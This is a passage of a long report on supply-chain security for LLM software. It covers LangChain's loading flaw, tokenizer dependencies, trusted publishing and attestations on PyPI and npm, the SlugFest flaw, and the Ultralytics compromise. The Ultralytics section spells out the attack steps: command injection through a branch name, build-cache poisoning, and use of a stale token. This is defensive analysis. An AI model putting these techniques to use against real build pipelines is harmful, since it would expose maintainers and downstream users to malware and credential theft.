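There is little evidence on how quickly users installed the fix. LangChain did not release a corrected version in the 0.1 or 0.2 series, so users of those series had to move to a newer one. Version 0.1.53, which is vulnerable, still had 10.7 million downloads between August and November 2026, eight to eleven months after the fix. Vulnerable versions therefore made up at least 2.3 per cent of all downloads in that period, and the share could be much higher because pepy.tech groups 79 per cent of downloads under "other".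 The share of working applications that were vulnerable could be lower than the share of downloads, because automated systems that reinstall neglected projects may account for many downloads of old versions.

Those who did update had to update again a few months later. Safety's *langchain-core* lists a second unsafe-loading flaw, CVE-2026-44843, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.3.2. Parts of LangChain's own code called the loading function with its most permissive setting, bypassing the stricter default the maintainers had introduced in December.

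The original mistake also existed in LangChain's JavaScript version, as GitLab's advisory database records. The Python and JavaScript packages both had the flaw because they shared a design, but they do not depend on each other, so a dependency graph would show no path between them.

### What a tokenizer does

PyPI's *tokie*, the page for a recent tokenizer library, shows how a tokenizer converts "Hello, world!" into numbers for BERT, an early language model from Google:

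| Piece of text | (start marker) | hello | , | world | ! | (end marker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 101 | 7592 | 1010 | 2088 | 999 | 102 |

This version of BERT does not distinguish capitals, so the tokenizer changed "Hello" to "hello" before looking it up.

*tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) describes tiktoken as a fast tokenizer for OpenAI's models that uses byte pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters, and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of rules. If the first four rules join h+e, l+l, he+ll and hell+o, the tokenizer turns "h e l l o" into "he l l o", "he ll o", "hell o" and finally "hello", which has its own number in the vocabulary. With different rules, the same word might become two or three pieces.

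A model needs the exact tokenizer used in its training because it has learned what each number stands for. The number 7592 stands for "hello" in BERT's vocabulary but may stand for unrelated text in another model's. With the wrong tokenizer, the model can receive nonsense without the program reporting an error. The number of tokens also differs. In the examples on the PyPI page for *toklen*, a token-counting tool, "hello world" has two tokens for GPT-2 and four for BERT, including the two markers.

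Applications that call a model over the internet usually send plain text, which the provider converts to tokens on its own servers. They use a local tokenizer mainly to estimate length and cost. In the copy of LiteLLM's requirements on MorphLLM, the comment beside both tiktoken and tokenizers is "for calculating usage". An error in the local tokenizer would produce a wrong bill or a request that is too long, but it would not change the text the model receives.

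### Who publishes the tokenizers

Two packages dominate tokenization. OpenAI publishes `tiktoken` for its own models, and Hugging Face publishes `tokenizers`, which supports many others. Model makers distribute vocabularies in formats that these packages can read, which encourages developers to use the same packages.

pepy.tech's *tokenizers* records 219.8 million downloads in 30 days in November 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *tiktoken* gives 212.5 million a month for tiktoken in July 2026, and about 1,200 packages that depend on it. In April 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* had recorded 6.2 million downloads a month and 619 dependent packages. Most of the demand for tokenizers comes from somewhere other than LiteLLM. Even if every download of LiteLLM led to one of tokenizers, that would explain at most 44 per cent of the total.

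Both packages change much more slowly than LiteLLM. By July 2026 OpenAI had released 20 versions of tiktoken in more than three years, fewer than the number of LiteLLM versions BerriAI has recently released in a typical month. Ecosyste.ms counts 51 commits by 19 people in the tiktoken repository and 1,729 by 112 people in the tokenizers repository. An unexpected release of tiktoken should therefore be easier to spot.

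Slow releases also keep users on the same few versions. Two versions of tokenizers accounted for 54 per cent of its downloads over a recent quarter, so a vulnerability in one release could affect a large share of users. A flaw confined to one LiteLLM release would affect a few per cent of its users.

Neither tokenizer needs secrets, but when the LiteLLM proxy loads tiktoken to count tokens, tiktoken's code runs in the process that decrypts the provider keys. An attacker who wanted those keys could therefore target tiktoken instead of the gateway.

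### Compiled code and vocabulary files

Both tokenizers contain code that a build machine has compiled into instructions for a particular type of processor. A developer can read an ordinary Python file but needs specialist tools to inspect a compiled one. Rebuilding the compiled file from source may not settle whether it is safe, because the result can differ from the distributed copy even when nobody has tampered with it.

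Each type of processor also needs its own file, which a different organisation may build. IBM's *tiktoken-0.9.0 metadata and description* offers versions that IBM compiled for its Power processors. Developers who install them rely on IBM's build system as well as OpenAI's source code.

A tokenizer also needs a vocabulary, which may come separately from the package. In tokie's example, the program downloads BERT's vocabulary from Hugging Face's model-sharing site when it runs, and a Python lock file does not cover that download. Unless the program checked the file against a known checksum, someone who altered the vocabulary could make a model read one word as another without changing any code.

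No compromise of tiktoken or Hugging Face's tokenizers was on public record as of early December 2026.

A developer who uses a tokenizer directly can replace it fairly easily, provided the new one produces exactly the same token IDs, which is easy to test by running both on a large amount of text. Tokie's developer advertises it as a fully accurate drop-in replacement for Hugging Face's package. The Python and JavaScript versions of toklen use different Hugging Face libraries but, according to its developer, always give the same token count. The vocabulary cannot be replaced, because the model was trained with it.

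A tokenizer is harder to replace when a developer gets it through another package. If LiteLLM requires the tokenizers library, a developer who prefers tokie has to persuade BerriAI to change the requirement, maintain a modified copy of LiteLLM, or stop using it.

### From DSPy down to a tokenizer

Both tokenizers are two steps down DSPy's dependency tree. The version ranges below come from LiteLLM 1.110.4, which BerriAI released on 25 November 2026.

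```
dspy
└─ litellm 1.110.4
   ├─ openai            2.20.0 or later, below 4.0.0
   ├─ tiktoken          0.8.0 or later, below 1.0
   ├─ tokenizers        0.21.0 or later, below 1.0
   ├─ huggingface-hub   0.34.0 or later, below 3.0
   └─ 18 other packages
```

LiteLLM lists tiktoken three times with different minimum versions, probably for different versions of Python, and the tree shows the lowest. A developer who chooses DSPy also accepts code from BerriAI, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the publishers of the other 18 packages, which have dependencies of their own.

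The ranges are tighter than they were in March 2026, when LiteLLM accepted any version of tokenizers. Hugging Face was testing version 1.0 of that package in November, but DSPy users will not receive the final version until BerriAI raises the limit. A fresh installation could still pick up a poisoned release numbered below 1.0.

Minimum version requirements have the opposite effect. LiteLLM 1.110.4 requires at least a version of certifi, a list of trusted certificate authorities, that was only about five weeks old when BerriAI published the release. Developers who want LiteLLM's latest fixes must therefore accept recent releases of other packages, even if they would rather wait.

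BerriAI is preparing a smaller package, litellm-core, without the proxy's command-line tools and dashboard. It will have the same runtime dependencies, so installing it would still bring in the tokenizers. Dropping a feature can eliminate tokenizer dependencies. For example, the much smaller litelm does not track costs, and neither of its two direct dependencies is a tokenizer.

The table uses downloads and dependents as rough signs of reach.

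| Kind | Signs of reach | Secrets exposed | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (LiteLLM) | 97.0 million downloads a month; DSPy requires it | Keys for every connected provider; logged prompts and answers | Easy for basic library calls; slow for a proxy with many users, budgets and records |
| Orchestration framework (langchain-core) | 158.0 million downloads a month; about 1,460 dependent packages in 2025 | Model keys, credentials for the agent's tools, conversations | Hard, because developers must rewrite much of the application |
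| Tokenizer (tokenizers, tiktoken) | 219.8 million and 212.5 million downloads a month; about 1,200 packages depend on tiktoken | None of its own, but any that the program loading it can read | Fairly easy for direct users if the numbers match exactly; hard for those who get it through another package |

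## Trusted publishing and attestations on PyPI and npm

Every package in DSPy's dependency tree reaches users through a registry, which needs a way to control who can upload. PyPI and npm now offer two safeguards. Trusted publishing authenticates uploads with a short-lived proof of identity from the CI system instead of a stored token. Attestations are signed records of where a file came from, which anyone can check after the upload.

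### How trusted publishing works

Suppose a project keeps its code in the GitHub repository `myorg/myproject` and publishes it with the workflow file `release.yml`. The maintainer logs in to PyPI and registers that owner, repository and workflow as the project's trusted publisher. According to GitHub's setup instructions, registering the wrong repository is equivalent to sharing an API token.

When the workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short statement, signed by GitHub, that names the repository and workflow behind that run. It follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to other services. *Trusted publishing* (2023), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build PyPI's system, explains that an attacker cannot forge a token even if they know exactly what it should contain, because they cannot produce GitHub's signature.

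The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI, which verifies the signature and compares the contents with the trusted publishers that maintainers have registered. If one matches, PyPI issues an API token that works for 15 minutes, and the workflow uses it to upload the files. According to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, the API token covers every project that has registered the same workflow, since one repository often produces several related packages.

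PyPI could have accepted GitHub's identity token directly, but issuing its own makes leaks easier to detect. All PyPI tokens start with the same few characters, a marker that identity tokens lack, so GitHub can search public repositories for leaked ones and PyPI can revoke them automatically.

On npm the process is much the same, and the publishing credential also expires within minutes.

A stored token exists even when the project isn't publishing anything, and a thief can use it from any computer. Short-lived tokens exist only around a release, so at LiteLLM's recent pace of about two releases a day, with one 15-minute token for each, a valid token would exist for about half an hour a day, or 2 per cent of the time.

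That figure applies only to thieves who have to wait for a release, because an attacker who can start the publishing workflow can obtain a new token at any time. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* page on trusted publishing warns that, by default, anyone who can commit to the repository can change when the workflow runs. PyPI checks the workflow's file name but not its contents. PyPI advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher as carefully as an API token.

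Maintainers can reduce the risk by building the package in one job and publishing it in another, so that build tools never run where the identity token is available. They can also require a person to approve each run of the publishing job. When someone leaves a project, the remaining maintainers also need to review its trusted publishers, because these belong to the project and stay in place after PyPI removes the person's access.

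### What an attestation contains

An attestation links a file's checksum to the workflow that published or built it. npm calls its attestations provenance. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a full provenance record gives the repository and commit, details of the workflow, how it built the file, and the date the record entered a public log. The type PyPI projects produce by default establishes only that an authorised publisher, such as a particular workflow in a particular repository, published the file.

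Older signing systems required maintainers to keep a private key for years, which gave thieves another secret to steal. PyPI and npm instead use Sigstore, a public signing service. PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, on its page about attestations, describes the process:

1. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It sends the public key and an identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate linking the key to the workflow's identity.
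3. The workflow signs the attestation with the private key and can then discard it.
4. Sigstore records the certificate in one public log and the signature in another.

PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if there is proof that both logs contain the matching entries. The logs reduce the need to trust Sigstore. If Sigstore's certificate authority issued a certificate to an impostor, the real project could find the entry, but only if someone was checking the logs.

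Checking an attestation shows whether the file has changed since the workflow signed it and which repository the workflow belonged to. Users can also compare attestations across releases. If every earlier version came from `myorg/myproject` but the newest came from another repository or has no attestation, someone other than the usual maintainers may have published it.

### What the two safeguards do not establish

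Trusted publishing and a valid attestation together show that a file came from a particular workflow in a particular repository. The code in that repository could still be harmful, the workflow's tools could be compromised, or the person who started the run could be dishonest. If a maintainer accepts a malicious change and publishes it in the usual way, the attestation is still valid and accurate.

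An attacker can also deceive an honest person into starting a malicious release. In the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer describes a campaign in which strangers contacted the maintainers of very popular packages and pressed them to install supposed review software from a direct download link. The maintainer objects that provenance identifies who published a package but cannot detect whether someone tricked the publisher.

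An attestation also does not contain everything an outsider needs to rebuild the file and compare the results. Solarin and colleagues found that rebuilds succeeded more often for packages with attestations, but mostly because the projects that adopt attestations also have more orderly build practices.

Attackers have already published malware with valid provenance records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm CloudSEK linked a campaign to a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance. The same problem arose with Ultralytics in December 2024, several worm releases on npm, and a second attack on LiteLLM in October 2026. The second LiteLLM attack produced a malicious release through the project's official pipeline, whereas the March attack used a stolen token.

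### Who checks the attestations

An attestation protects a user only if somebody checks it. To check attestations on npm, users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, after installing packages, according to *Are we attested yet?*, a site that tracks attestations for the 500 most downloaded npm packages. Python's installers did not check attestations either when PyPI introduced them. PyPI's advice to developers after the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 covered lock files and waiting periods for new releases, but did not include an installer setting that checks attestations.

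pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional check since November 2025. It refuses a version if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier version. For example, if version 1.4 has provenance and version 1.5 has none, pnpm refuses to install 1.5. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned this check on, and tested how well it works.

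With the version of pnpm used in the main test, the check blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of those failures were caused by one release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older series. The failure rate was higher among recently updated packages, at 7.6 per cent. These rates are low, but a developer whose installation fails because of a legitimate security fix may well turn the check off.

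The benefits were also limited. The check can detect an attack only if an earlier release of the package had evidence to compare with, and only 17.5 per cent of the attacked npm packages in the study had such a release. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed past attacks and found 17 malicious releases that the check would have flagged, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding their own evidence. Many attackers presumably did not add any because so few users were checking.

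A stricter check that compares the full identity in each attestation closes some of that gap but produces many false alarms. It raised an alert for 75.8 per cent of packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag name, which often changes between releases. Comparing only the repository would avoid that problem but would pass any malicious release from the project's own repository.

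### How many packages use them

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and attestations in November 2024. npm introduced them in the opposite order. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced provenance in April 2023, and trusted publishing became generally available in July 2025, according to GitHub (2025). PyPI projects now get attestations automatically when they combine trusted publishing with the standard GitHub publishing action, as Sigstore explains. According to npm's documentation, npm packages get them automatically with any trusted publisher if both the repository and the package are public, though maintainers can switch this off.

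At the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. That is about 7 per cent of the packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues collected from PyPI two months later. These projects publish more than most, since trusted publishers accounted for over 20 per cent of the files uploaded during the year. Attestations accompanied 17 per cent of uploads.

Estimates for 2026 of how many packages have attestations differ widely. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of every package in four registries, including PyPI and npm, and found attestations for 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. In three samples, Santos-Grueiro found attestations for 43 per cent of npm packages and 40 per cent of PyPI packages.

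Both results can be right. Santos-Grueiro counted a package if any of its releases had an attestation, and included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one of the samples, 13.7 per cent of randomly chosen candidates met the four-release minimum. The low figures therefore cover whole registries, including abandoned projects, while the high ones cover packages that still get regular updates. Regularly updated packages are closer to what an LLM application installs.

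Figures for the most popular packages are older. Shortly after PyPI launched support for attestations in November 2024, 20 of its 360 most downloaded packages had them, or just over 5 per cent, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, the announcement on Python's discussion forum. A package could get an attestation only with its next release, so the count was bound to rise.

These counts don't separate LLM libraries from other packages. The best documented case is LiteLLM, which adopted trusted publishing only after attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish malicious versions in March 2026. Telnyx, a communications library that the same attackers compromised that month, also adopted it only after the attack. By then PyPI had offered the feature for almost three years.

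### npm's withdrawal of long-lived tokens

Adoption on npm has depended partly on mandates. In September 2025, attackers put malware into 18 packages that belonged to a single maintainer. A week later, a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud compromised 195 npm packages and published more than 500 malicious versions. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub responded by planning to require two-factor login when publishing from a maintainer's own computer, make tokens expire after seven days, and expand the use of trusted publishing.

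The following month, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) gave maintainers five weeks' notice that GitHub would revoke every "classic" npm token, which gave broad access to a maintainer's account, and stop issuing new ones. Maintainers could still store granular tokens, which cover only chosen packages and actions, so the change removed only the most dangerous kind of stored token.

The change pushed some maintainers towards trusted publishing. One of them, writing on philna.sh (2026), had been using a long-lived token to automate releases and had to change the workflow before publishing an update. npm's documentation helped, but it left out some necessary steps or did not make them obvious.

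Others kept a token because trusted publishing lacked features they needed. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publisher per package, which was awkward for projects that release stable and test versions through separate workflows. GitHub then removed that limit (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Maintainers also needed a token to move labels such as "latest", which sets the version npm installs by default. GitHub ended that requirement on 30 September (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026).

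In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, which lets a workflow submit a version without releasing it. A maintainer then approves the release with a second factor, such as a security key. An attacker who controls only the workflow can therefore submit a malicious version but cannot release it, whereas trusted publishing alone would not prevent the release. Staged publishing is optional, and its protection depends on the maintainer noticing that something is wrong before approving. On PyPI, maintainers can require a similar approval through GitHub before the publishing job starts.

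Projects that cannot use trusted publishing can create npm tokens that only submit versions for approval, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). Such a token can still move labels and mark versions as deprecated, so GitHub advises maintainers to protect it like any other token. Automated projects can use these tokens to keep submitting releases after npm blocks direct publishing, which it plans to do in January 2027.

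Some maintainers prefer not to publish from CI. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, says publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login is the most secure option for many projects, because it involves fewer hidden parts than a CI system. It recommends this especially for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. For a project like LiteLLM, however, someone would have to publish by hand about twice a day. Manual releases also usually lack provenance, which is why pnpm's check blocked semver 6.3.1.

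### SlugFest

In October 2026 the security firm Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, which it named SlugFest. GitHub gives each repository a number and a name in the form owner/name. If the owner renames or transfers the repository, the number stays the same, but somebody else may be able to take the old name. GitHub's identity tokens contained both, but npm checked only the name.

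If a maintainer registered a trusted publisher and later moved or deleted the repository, whoever took the old name next could therefore publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom confirmed this with its own package and repositories.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million total downloads and more than a million a month. Most were small, and the average was several hundred downloads a month, compared with about 97 million for LiteLLM. Bloom left out names that GitHub already blocks from reuse, including those of repositories that people copied more than 100 times in the week before the owner renamed or deleted their account. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*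 (2026), the flaw affected only packages that had never published a version from the registered repository. A small package can still matter if a popular one depends on it, but the published totals do not show how often that was the case.

A malicious release through this route would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That name matched the one the maintainer had registered, so a user who compared only names would have found nothing wrong.

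Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) notes that the fix came on 2 October, almost four months after the report. Bloom's researcher said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

A new trusted publisher on npm now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it. This expiry cancels permissions that maintainers set up but never used, which were the ones at risk. The first successful release ties the trusted publisher to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether npm had applied the permanent identity to trusted publishers already in use before the change.

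GitHub knew about the general problem before Bloom's report. On 23 April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that identity tokens would include permanent numbers in the field that cloud services such as AWS normally check, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise gain access to the previous owner's cloud resources. The change applied by default to repositories created after 18 June. It did not fix the problem on npm, which made its own comparison.

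PyPI had avoided the error for GitHub projects. When a maintainer registers a trusted publisher, PyPI looks up and stores the repository owner's permanent ID number, then compares it with the number in each identity token. PyPI still identifies the repository by name, but only the original owner can create another repository that passes the check. PyPI lacks this protection for GitLab projects, as its documentation warns maintainers.

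| Registry and code host | What the registry checks | Can a stranger who takes over the owner's old name publish? |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI with GitHub | Names and the owner's permanent number | No |
| PyPI with GitLab | Names | Yes |
| npm with GitHub, before 2 October 2026 | Names, at least until the first release | Yes, if the project had not yet published this way |
| npm with GitHub, since 2 October 2026 | Names for up to 48 hours, then the permanent identity set by the first release | Only within the first 48 hours, before that release |

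### Dependence on GitHub

Some developers object that these systems make open-source publishing depend on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. PyPI's trusted publishing and automatic attestations both supported only GitHub at first. In the forum discussion of PyPI's attestations, one developer asked how projects hosted elsewhere could take part, then found that the manual method also relied on GitHub's CI system.

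The registries reply that the design works with any provider that can issue suitable identity tokens. PyPI (2023) made this point when it launched trusted publishing and said it wanted to add other services. By March 2026 it supported GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, a company that builds software packages, and offered attestations for all its providers. PyPI (2025) also began testing support for GitLab servers that organisations run themselves. According to GitHub, npm accepts GitLab and, since April 2026, CircleCI.

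Adding a provider takes work, however, because each one puts different information in its identity tokens and so needs its own code, as Larson explains in a guide for registries from the Open Source Security Foundation. A registry that checked only the fields common to all providers would often lack the information to identify a publisher safely. A developer who runs a small code server at home is therefore unlikely to get the same support as a GitHub user. PyPI's weaker check for GitLab shows that even official support does not guarantee equal protection.

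For a project that already uses GitHub, trusted publishing adds little new dependence. If its maintainers stored a PyPI token in GitHub's CI system, an attacker who broke into GitHub could already have taken the token or changed the source code. Trusted publishing removes the stored token, which prevents many thefts that are easier than breaking into GitHub. The concern about concentration is stronger for projects that would move to GitHub just to use these features, because each move increases the number of packages that a failure at GitHub could affect.

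npm is a special case because GitHub also runs the registry. One company can then host the source code, run the build, vouch for the workflow's identity and decide whether to accept the upload. SlugFest was a failure in the last of these steps. GitHub's identity tokens contained the information needed to prevent it, and PyPI, an independent registry, had been using that information correctly.

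## Ultralytics, December 2024: a build system made to publish malware

In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Its developer, also called Ultralytics, makes the YOLO models, which locate and identify objects in images. The package isn't an LLM library, but its maintainers published it with GitHub's CI system and PyPI's trusted publishing, as many LLM libraries' maintainers do. Attackers have since used the same weaknesses against LLM libraries.

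According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker first compromised the project's GitHub workflows and later used one of the project's PyPI tokens, without exploiting any flaw in PyPI. OSV's public vulnerability database entry *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) includes a statement from Ultralytics that the malicious code was in the files on PyPI but not in the public repository.

The security firm ReversingLabs put the package's total downloads at about 60 million. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports, based on the firm's own data, that the package was present in 10 per cent of cloud environments. Many people also installed it indirectly, as a dependency of other software such as the Impact Pack, an extension for the image-generation tool ComfyUI.

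### How a stranger's text became a command

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a pull request. The proposed code is usually in a branch, a named line of development, in the contributor's own copy of the repository. A project can set an automated workflow to run whenever someone opens a pull request. Under GitHub's ordinary trigger, the workflow has no access to the project's stored secrets if the request comes from an outside contributor's copy.

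A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs the workflow with the project's permissions. Legit Security's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* explains that such a run can read the project's secrets and, unless the maintainers have restricted it, change the repository. Projects use this trigger for tasks that need write access, such as labelling, answering or reformatting contributions.

Ultralytics used this trigger for a workflow that tidied the formatting of proposed code. One step inserted the name of the contributor's branch directly into a command. The machine read the whole command as instructions, so the attacker added an instruction of their own by writing it into a branch name. Maintainers can prevent this by passing the name as a separate value, which the machine treats only as text.

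The added instruction ran a script that collected credentials. These included keys to the project's bot account, its build cache and PyPI, according to *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025). Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits who had helped build PyPI's trusted publishing, led the public investigation of the attack.

The attacker used the cache to get from the formatting workflow to the release. CI systems cache files from earlier runs to avoid downloading them again, and workflows in the same repository can share the cache. The attacker put altered files in it, and the publishing workflow later loaded them and ran the code in them while building the package.

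The attacker deleted the script, but GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, had kept a copy. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* traces the script to a demonstration that the security researcher Adnan Khan had already published. It also points out that the attacker could have changed the repository directly but took the secrets instead. Tampering with the build cache was harder for outsiders to spot than a change to the source code.

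### Why these workflows are hard to secure

The people who investigated the attack blame different things. Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) lists the trigger as the root cause. Legit Security considers the trigger risky, but harmful only if the workflow also uses something the contributor controls. Woodruff blames the project's security practices. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on GitHub, which has warned about the danger in its documentation since 2021 but still has not added a safeguard to the trigger.

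The project's history suggests that warning maintainers is not enough. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), Khan reported the same kind of flaw to Ultralytics on 14 August 2024. The maintainers released a fix that day, but reintroduced the flaw in a version released ten days later. Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes a similar flaw, found in 2021, in PyPI's own repository, where a workflow could also run commands hidden in a branch name.

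The flaw was also easy to overlook. The dangerous line was in a shared action that Ultralytics kept in a separate repository, so a reviewer who read only the formatting workflow would have missed it. The publishing workflow used no text from outsiders, but it was exposed because it shared a cache with a workflow that did. A reviewer who checked the two workflows separately could have approved both.

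Khan advises never running untrusted code with the main branch's authority if any other workflow in the repository uses the cache. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, notes that untrusted code can include dependencies. A poisoned release of a package that a project uses only for testing could therefore alter the cache and, through it, the project's next release. Widely shared packages can spread malware this way as well as by running inside the applications that install them.

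### The first wave came through the trusted workflow

The table gives the exposure window for each version, the time between its upload and its removal. All times are in UTC.

| Version | Uploaded | Exposure window | Route to PyPI | What the malware did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Project's workflow | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Project's workflow | Mined cryptocurrency |
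| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | API token | Sent out environment variables |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | API token | Mined cryptocurrency |

The project's bot account started the release of 8.3.41. Woodruff believes the attacker controlled that account and had used it to remove a check that let only Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, start a release.

After removing 8.3.41, Ultralytics published 8.3.42 as a clean replacement. Snyk's timeline shows that Jocher's account started this release, but the workflow again used the poisoned cache. Users who updated to remove the malware therefore reinstalled it.

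Both versions contained code that ran when a program created a YOLO model. On Linux machines and newer Macs, this code downloaded software that used the processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero.

Mining is easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. Less than three hours after the first upload, a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Early the next morning, another user reported that the PyPI files differed from the repository. The release stayed up for almost four more hours.

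### The second wave used a leftover token

Ultralytics released two clean versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44. About 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42, the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 directly to PyPI, without using the project's workflow. PyPI found that the attacker had used an API token that was still available to the workflow and may have been there since before the project adopted trusted publishing. Woodruff says more definitely that the project had not used the token since that change but had never removed it.

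Ultralytics (2024) dates the change to 6 October in its notes for version 8.3.6. The maintainers could have revoked the token then, or on 5 December, when they knew someone had broken into their build system. Trusted publishing gives a project a safer way to publish but doesn't disable the old one. PyPI lets projects use both because some platforms they publish from don't support trusted publishing.

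It is unclear why the attacker did not use the token from the start. Woodruff lists it among the secrets stolen through the formatting workflow. If that is right, the attacker could have published directly on 4 December. Nesbitt writes that the pull request could not reach the publishing credentials directly. That would explain why the attacker went through the cache, but not how they got the token later.

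As soon as a program imported version 8.3.45, the package sent the attacker the program's environment variables, including any API keys, and a list of files. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) examined the data at the two web addresses that received it, one for Linux and one for macOS. The first request they found had arrived 51 seconds after the upload to PyPI.

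The attacker used a free service that kept only the first 100 requests to each URL. The Linux URL reached that limit in 43 seconds, with requests from 24 IP addresses, and the macOS URL reached it within about 70 seconds. Each run of the malware sent two requests, so the attacker probably collected data from about 100 runs. Schulz and colleagues could also read the data, so anyone else who found the URLs in the package might have seen the stolen keys.

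Of the 196 recorded requests, 94 came from GitHub's CI machines, so an attack on one project's build system quickly reached other projects' build systems. Some of the requests may have come from security companies' automated scanners, which also install new releases within seconds.

The official vulnerability record in OSV could mislead users of 8.3.45. It describes only a cryptocurrency miner and rates the effect on confidentiality as "none", so someone who relied on it would have had no reason to replace their keys. It also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although Schulz and colleagues found no malicious code in them.

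No download count is available for the four malicious versions. BeyondMachines' *Ultralytics YOLO11 AI model on PyPI hijacked to inject cryptominer* reports about 260,000 downloads in 24 hours across all versions of the package, and at least one malicious version was available for a total of just under 22 hours. At that rate, users would have downloaded malicious versions at most about 240,000 times. The real number must be lower because some users had pinned earlier versions.

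### What the attestations revealed

PyPI had launched attestations about three weeks before the attack, and ultralytics was among the first packages to have them. They did not stop the malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The project's real workflow had built both, so their attestations were valid and named the right repository.

The attestations and Sigstore's public logs helped investigators trace the attack. They showed that the first two malicious versions came from the workflow rather than from someone with a stolen token, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or enter during the build. The attestations also identified the exact state of the source code, which did not contain the malicious code. Investigators then found the poisoned cache in the build.

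The second wave, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a direct upload with a token. If the first two versions had also lacked attestations, investigators might have assumed that all four came from a single stolen credential. Revoking that credential would have left the poisoned cache in place.

Jocher described the incident as a sophisticated attack that had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Gooding reports that Woodruff disputed both claims, saying that the signing had worked as intended and that the attacker had used a ready-made script against a type of weakness public since at least 2021.

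An installer check like pnpm's could have caught the second wave, because 8.3.45 lacked the attestations that earlier releases had. PyPI expected such checks to make this type of attack less effective, but they would not have caught the first wave.

### What Ultralytics and PyPI changed

Ultralytics paused automatic releases after the first wave and blocked the account behind the pull requests. Its release notes for 8.3.43 list a "PyPI publishing security fix", but repairing the workflow did not prevent the second wave because the token still worked. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* notes that the company announced 8.3.44 without mentioning the attack.

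Version 8.3.48 brought more thorough changes. According to Ultralytics' *New Release*, the maintainers split publishing into separate stages for checking, building, uploading and notification, which lets them limit each stage's permissions. They also stopped using cached files when installing Python packages in the publishing workflow, closing the path the attacker had used in the first wave.

PyPI's staff opened two tracking issues. One concerned tokens that go unused while a project publishes through trusted publishing, which strongly suggests that the maintainers can revoke them. The other concerned projects that run their publishing job in a protected GitHub environment, where they can require a person's approval, but haven't configured PyPI to require that environment. This second issue played no part in the Ultralytics attack. PyPI's staff also advised maintainers to avoid `pull_request_target`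 and shared caches in build and release workflows, and to replace every long-lived secret after a compromise.

Similar attacks continued. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists a stale long-lived token as part of the April 2026 compromise of lightning, a library for training models. In May, attackers used cache poisoning against mistralai, the client library for Mistral's models, and guardrails-ai, which checks models' output. In March, they had exploited the same trigger at Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers ran in CI.

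## LiteLLM, March 2026: a stolen publishing token

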